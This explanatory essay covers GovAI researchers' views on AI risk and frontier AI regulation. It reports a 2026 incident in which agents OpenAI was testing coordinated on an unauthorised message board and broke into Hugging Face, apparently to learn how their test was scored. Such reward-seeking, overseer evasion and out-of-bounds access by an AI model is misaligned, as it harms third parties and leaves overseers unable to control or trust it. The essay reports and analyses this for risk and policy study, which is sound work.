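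In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of the METR investigators was Ajeya Cotra, a former member of GovAI's advisory board. According to METR's figures, as given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 joined the attack. They appear to have been trying mainly to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

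This is evidence against Garfinkel's view of power-seeking, because the agents had a narrow, dull aim and unauthorised access to other people's computers was useful for it. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. His prediction was about systems whose trainers consistently punish harmful behaviour, whereas these agents were taking a hacking test. Breaking into computers was part of the task, and they broke into the wrong ones, which is closer to an ordinary error than to an attempt to take over the world.

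The motive also complicates his point about goals. Training probably did shape what the agents wanted while it made them capable, as he predicted. But it seems to have taught them to care about the score, which was only a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted. Carlsmith had warned about this kind of substitution.

Garfinkel expected people to notice worrying behaviour early and train it away. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. So the warning sign he predicted did appear, but it did not lead to a correction in time.

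He had also written, tentatively, that he would feel more optimistic if power-seeking arose from many systems interacting, because keeping humans involved could then do more good. In this case the danger did come from a group, but the agents had made their own channel for coordinating without human approval. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post about the report, describes an agent that saw what another was doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. Garfinkel thought training could produce this reaction, though here it was not reliable enough.

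The investigation has limits. Nearly all its data came from one week, OpenAI's terms restricted it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a second source of evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that one of the report's three threat models covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from this to be low. METR later reviewed that judgement. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do greater harm. METR gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

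That should worry someone who shares Garfinkel's optimism. If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve, and his 15 per cent estimate for the third claim depends on alignment being manageable. But neither METR document shows that permanent loss of human control is likely, and the Hugging Face attack caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. The documents also don't support the sudden jump in the classic story, since many agents working together caused the attack.

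The field's evidence has improved since Garfinkel complained about thought experiments. Four large developers took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside those companies. Garfinkel's test for justification drift was whether the reasons for concern had changed. They have changed since 2018, but some of the change came from watching real systems misbehave.

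### What Garfinkel has said since

Garfinkel's introductions to GovAI's annual reports indicate how his public emphasis has changed, though he wrote them partly for donors and gave no probabilities.

In the report for 2023, GovAI's director wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to AI. He noted that company leaders had signed a letter suggesting future systems could threaten human survival, and that governments had discussed losing control of the technology. He added that many of the risks and benefits were still uncertain.

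A year later, his note in GovAI's 2024 report focused mainly on uncertainty. It gave roughly equal space to people who feared that regulation or technical barriers would hold AI back and to people who feared society was unprepared for it. Among specific worries, he listed loss of control last, after biological weapons, job losses, cyberattacks, political speech and overreliance on AI. He attributed these concerns to "some commentators" without saying how far he shared them.

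By early 2026 he was much more certain about AI's importance. He wrote in GovAI's 2025 report that "the key question is no longer whether AI will transform the world" but how decision-makers can shape the change. He mentioned harms ranging from economic disruption to threats to national security, but not human extinction or loss of control.

He may still worry about them. "National security" is a broad term, and a think tank that wants to work with governments of different parties has reason to use their vocabulary. His GovAI staff page also features *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which he co-wrote and which warns that further AI progress could produce extremely dangerous capabilities. The notes show that he has become more confident in AI's impact since 2018, but not whether he would still say 0.4 per cent.

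### Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk

In 2018, Garfinkel complained that arguments about AI risk relied on vague concepts. Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, made a more explicit claim in a GovAI paper from December 2025. He considered one kind of misuse, in which a lone attacker uses AI to start an epidemic. The conclusions are Righetti's and not Garfinkel's.

Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not say how many people might die. Righetti built a simple model to connect the two, using historical cases, expert judgements and the frequency of comparable events. According to the summary in GovAI's report, he made two assumptions about what AI would do:

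- It raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza.
- It also enables them to design a worrying plan of attack.

Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, or from about one epidemic every 670 years to one every 100. Righetti estimated that this would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to a cost of about $100 billion.

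Dividing the 12,000 deaths a year by the 0.85 percentage point (0.0085) increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 12,000 is therefore an average over many years with no attack and a very few with enormous losses.

Righetti's estimate would fall to 1,200 deaths a year if the typical epidemic killed 140,000 people. With the original death toll, it would be about 2,100 if AI only doubled the starting risk, to 0.3 per cent. The estimate would rise if AI also helped people discover new viruses, and fall with good safeguards.

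Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to his, but every forecast was highly uncertain. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though reviewers who have just read a detailed model may stay close to its estimate.

The assumption about AI's abilities is the easiest part to check as new models appear. Another study GovAI's team worked on found that language models had already passed thresholds of biological capability that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. It is much harder to test whether attacks would increase if more people were able to carry them out, because that depends on how many of those people would want to kill strangers.

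## How does Anderljung think frontier AI should be regulated?

Anderljung thinks governments should regulate how companies develop frontier AI as well as how people use it. He has favoured broad legal duties that become more specific as regulators learn. He has since also looked at how society can cope with dangerous AI abilities that regulation fails to contain. He wrote his main papers with others, so it is often hard to tell which arguments are his own.

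### The 2023 proposal

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out three problems with the most capable models.

- **Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.** A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Users also discover new abilities after release. For example, they found that models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step.
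- **Misuse is hard to prevent.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this. The same request can also be harmless from a company's copywriter and harmful from a propagandist.
- **Abilities spread.** In 2023 an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make it work), people posted them online within a week.

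These problems weaken the usual approach of regulating AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or policing. A health regulator can supervise a hospital, but not a criminal who has downloaded the same model, and no one can recall a model once its weights are public. The paper therefore proposed regulation that would start before release and have three parts.

The first part was a process for setting safety standards. Companies would test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine them, and keep checking them after release. The results would determine how a company could release a model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might need identity checks on its users. A company should not release a model that can design a pandemic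 pathogen and order its manufacture.

Regulators would also need to see what companies were doing, through compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Otherwise they could not know which models needed attention or whether the standards worked.

The third part was enforcement. Anderljung and his co-authors expected voluntary certification to be too weak, and discussed giving a regulator the power to fine companies, or requiring companies to hold a licence. A company might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, since thieves could steal a model or staff could use it internally before its release. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

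Anderljung was one of three people credited with the largest role in writing and organising the paper, along with Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who were both then at OpenAI. He is often called its lead author, but the first six of its 24 names are in alphabetical order. Other authors worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. Not every author endorsed every claim. Some, for instance, wanted to define frontier AI by whether a developer was pushing beyond existing abilities, so that nobody would first have to judge whether a model might be dangerous.

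### The dispute over licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper. The same month, he published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that licensing could create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent.

Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never cause harm. If regulators demand such a guarantee, companies can only keep the model to themselves and sell a restricted service based on it. Their staff would still have the full version, which they could study, modify and use to build better models. If AI became extremely powerful, a few companies would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments regulating them. Other people would try to steal the models or take over the organisations that held them.

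Howard also doubted that licensing could work, because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could train models together on the graphics chips in their gaming computers. Stopping them would require monitoring personal computers everywhere. He preferred to regulate risky uses, hold people liable for harm, and make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thought open models would let far more people help with defence.

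Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that licensing could concentrate power, that governments could abuse it, and that companies could capture their regulators. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs in the industry. They called open release an important public good, but wanted companies to hold back potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe.

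These measures would help smaller companies compete, but they would not solve the main problem Howard raised, because a subsidy does not give the public access to the full model. He was right that the paper said too little about this.

Howard's case against regulating development is weaker. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but rules that apply only to customers' use would not have covered that test. Liability is also a poor deterrent for someone planning a biological attack, who already expects to break the law.

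Enforcing a licensing system depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. If only large data centres can do it, licensing can work without monitoring every gamer's computer. So far, companies with such data centres have built the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to concentrate on regulating use and defending against attacks, which is close to what Howard wanted.

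### Broad duties or exact tests

The 2023 paper left open how detailed the law should be. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung, Garfinkel and colleagues recommended starting mostly with broad duties, having regulators and outside experts closely oversee how companies meet them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They thought the law would probably become more specific over time. Licensing was not among their three main recommendations.

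They suggested asking how well people understand a risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty companies need, and how far companies' interests match the public's. Exact rules make more sense when the risk and the remedy are clear. Who writes the rules also matters, because legislation is slow to change and industry may dominate the bodies that set technical standards.

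A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities, for example, could be written at three levels of detail. The broadest version would require companies to use "adequate methods" for testing their systems. A more detailed version would name the kinds of ability to test for and require that testers be independent and that the results inform decisions about release. The most exact version would prescribe the whole procedure. It might list 200 biology questions, allow the model ten attempts at each, and forbid release above a certain score.

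An inspector could easily check compliance with the exact rule, but a company could pass the test with a dangerous model. For example, the model might do badly on the questions alone but much better with a search engine and specialist software. Getting a model to show its full ability takes skill, and the best method varies between models. Schuett and colleagues therefore preferred a broad duty for now, because each company knows its own models best.

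For reporting, however, they concluded that the law should specify exactly what companies must disclose, because governments already have a fairly clear idea of what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

The case for broad testing duties depends heavily on the regulator. The authors assumed that regulators lack expertise and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, but also that regulators are better at judging companies' methods than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is plausible because spotting a bad test is often easier than designing a good one. But a regulator with too few experts may simply accept whatever a company calls adequate, and then even a crude but exact test would be better.

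Outside auditors could help with this. Anderljung co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which GovAI summarises as a plan for independent experts to verify what developers say about safety and security. But auditors would need enough access to a company's systems, and enough independence from it, to find problems the company would rather not report.

### Coping with abilities that spread

Anderljung also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which starts from a limit of the 2023 proposal. It becomes harder to control which systems people build, and who gets them, as more developers become able to make advanced AI. He and his co-authors argued that society must therefore also reduce the harm a given ability causes once it has spread.

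Anderljung and his co-authors divided the possible measures against harmful uses of AI into avoiding such use, defending against it and remedying its effects. If AI makes it easier to attack hospital computers, for instance, the police can deter some attackers by catching others. Hospitals can fix weaknesses in their software so that attacks fail, and keep backups so that they can still treat patients when one succeeds.

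Society would have to keep repeating three steps: identify and assess the risks, find possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. The authors called a society that can do this well "resilient". They expected resilience to be especially hard to achieve with AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and it is not always obvious how a particular use leads to harm.

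This is the closest Anderljung has since come to answering Howard, though it is not a direct reply. Both want stronger defences, and Howard had himself proposed securing equipment such as DNA printers, but they still disagree about whether to restrict the models. Adaptation reduces the need for restrictions where defence is cheap and quick, as with a software update. Where defence takes years, as it might with a new pathogen, adaptation is a weaker substitute, and restricting a model could at least give defenders more time.

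### The EU Code of Practice

Anderljung helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice, which combines broad duties with more detailed guidance. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, harms on a very large scale), and report serious incidents. The Code explains how companies can meet these and other duties.

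The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists him as a vice-chair of Working Group 4, alongside Anka Reuel. This group worked on how companies should govern systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the group wrote the safety and security chapter with two other groups.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, and reports on its models to the EU's AI Office. It must also limit the harm its models could do and protect them from theft. This resembles the approach in *From Principles to Rules*. In both, companies choose many of their own methods and a public body judges them. The idea didn't necessarily come from Anderljung, though. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the process, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice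 published* (2025).

The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then approved it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google promised to sign but said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

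The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines was due to start a year later. In late 2026 the Code is still voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Lowering safeguards because of a rival

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), Anderljung and four co-authors examined whether companies' safety frameworks would let them weaken the strong safeguards they had promised if a rival released an equally capable model with weak ones. They thought the EU Code seemed to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to protect it from theft, but found it less clear whether the company could do the same for other safeguards.

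They read the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is much stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, which clearly stated that they might lower their safeguards, than for Amazon, which only compared its models with "existing tools", a phrase that might include other companies' models.

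A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, refusing the same request may cost the careful company money without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues replied that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. They considered the last condition unlikely because two models may have different strengths.

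The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a second company starts offering a model that gives dangerous health advice, more people will receive that advice. A second model also raises the risk of loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

A company might also misjudge its rival, since it cannot see all the rival's safeguards and has a commercial reason to think them weak. Even if companies judge their rivals accurately, decisions that don't look reckless individually could add up to a serious problem. If ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 5 per cent, total risk ends up 63 per cent higher.

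OpenAI's framework has some protection against this, because the company would have to confirm what its rival had done, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That should slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it, since the least careful company could keep lowering the standard others have to beat. Dafoe would call this a structural risk, and it is a good argument for a legal minimum that binds every company.

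The study covered written policies and gave no example of a company using such a clause, so it is evidence of a loophole but not of how much harm the loophole has done.

### Measuring how far AI does AI research

Anderljung does not seem to have published a separate statement of his views in 2026, so the best guide to his recent thinking is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a March paper on which he was senior author. It examines how outsiders could tell how much AI research is being done by AI systems, and whether people can still supervise it.

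They were most concerned about what they called the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. For example, if AI lets a team run ten times as many experiments but the staff can check only twice as many, the gap grows. AI could also narrow the gap by helping people find errors or by making fewer mistakes itself.

The authors reviewed existing research and proposed 14 measures, but did not collect any data for them. The measures include:

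- how AI performs on safety research compared with research that makes models more capable
- how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend on oversight
- how many faults remain in AI-written code after different levels of human checking
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval
- how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour

No single measure is reliable. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because the company is short of money. The paper therefore recommended using several measures together. For example, there is good reason to worry if AI is making more of the important decisions while more faults are getting through.

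They wanted companies to start tracking these figures and governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Independent researchers could estimate some of the others, such as staff numbers, from public sources. This would provide visibility similar to what Anderljung and colleagues had called for in 2023, but for work done before a model reaches the public.

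If OpenAI had been sending a regulator such reports, with counts of incidents like its agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, someone outside the company might have asked about the boards before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI would have had to notice these incidents and class them as misbehaviour, and Chan and colleagues acknowledged that companies still need to define such incidents and build ways to detect them.
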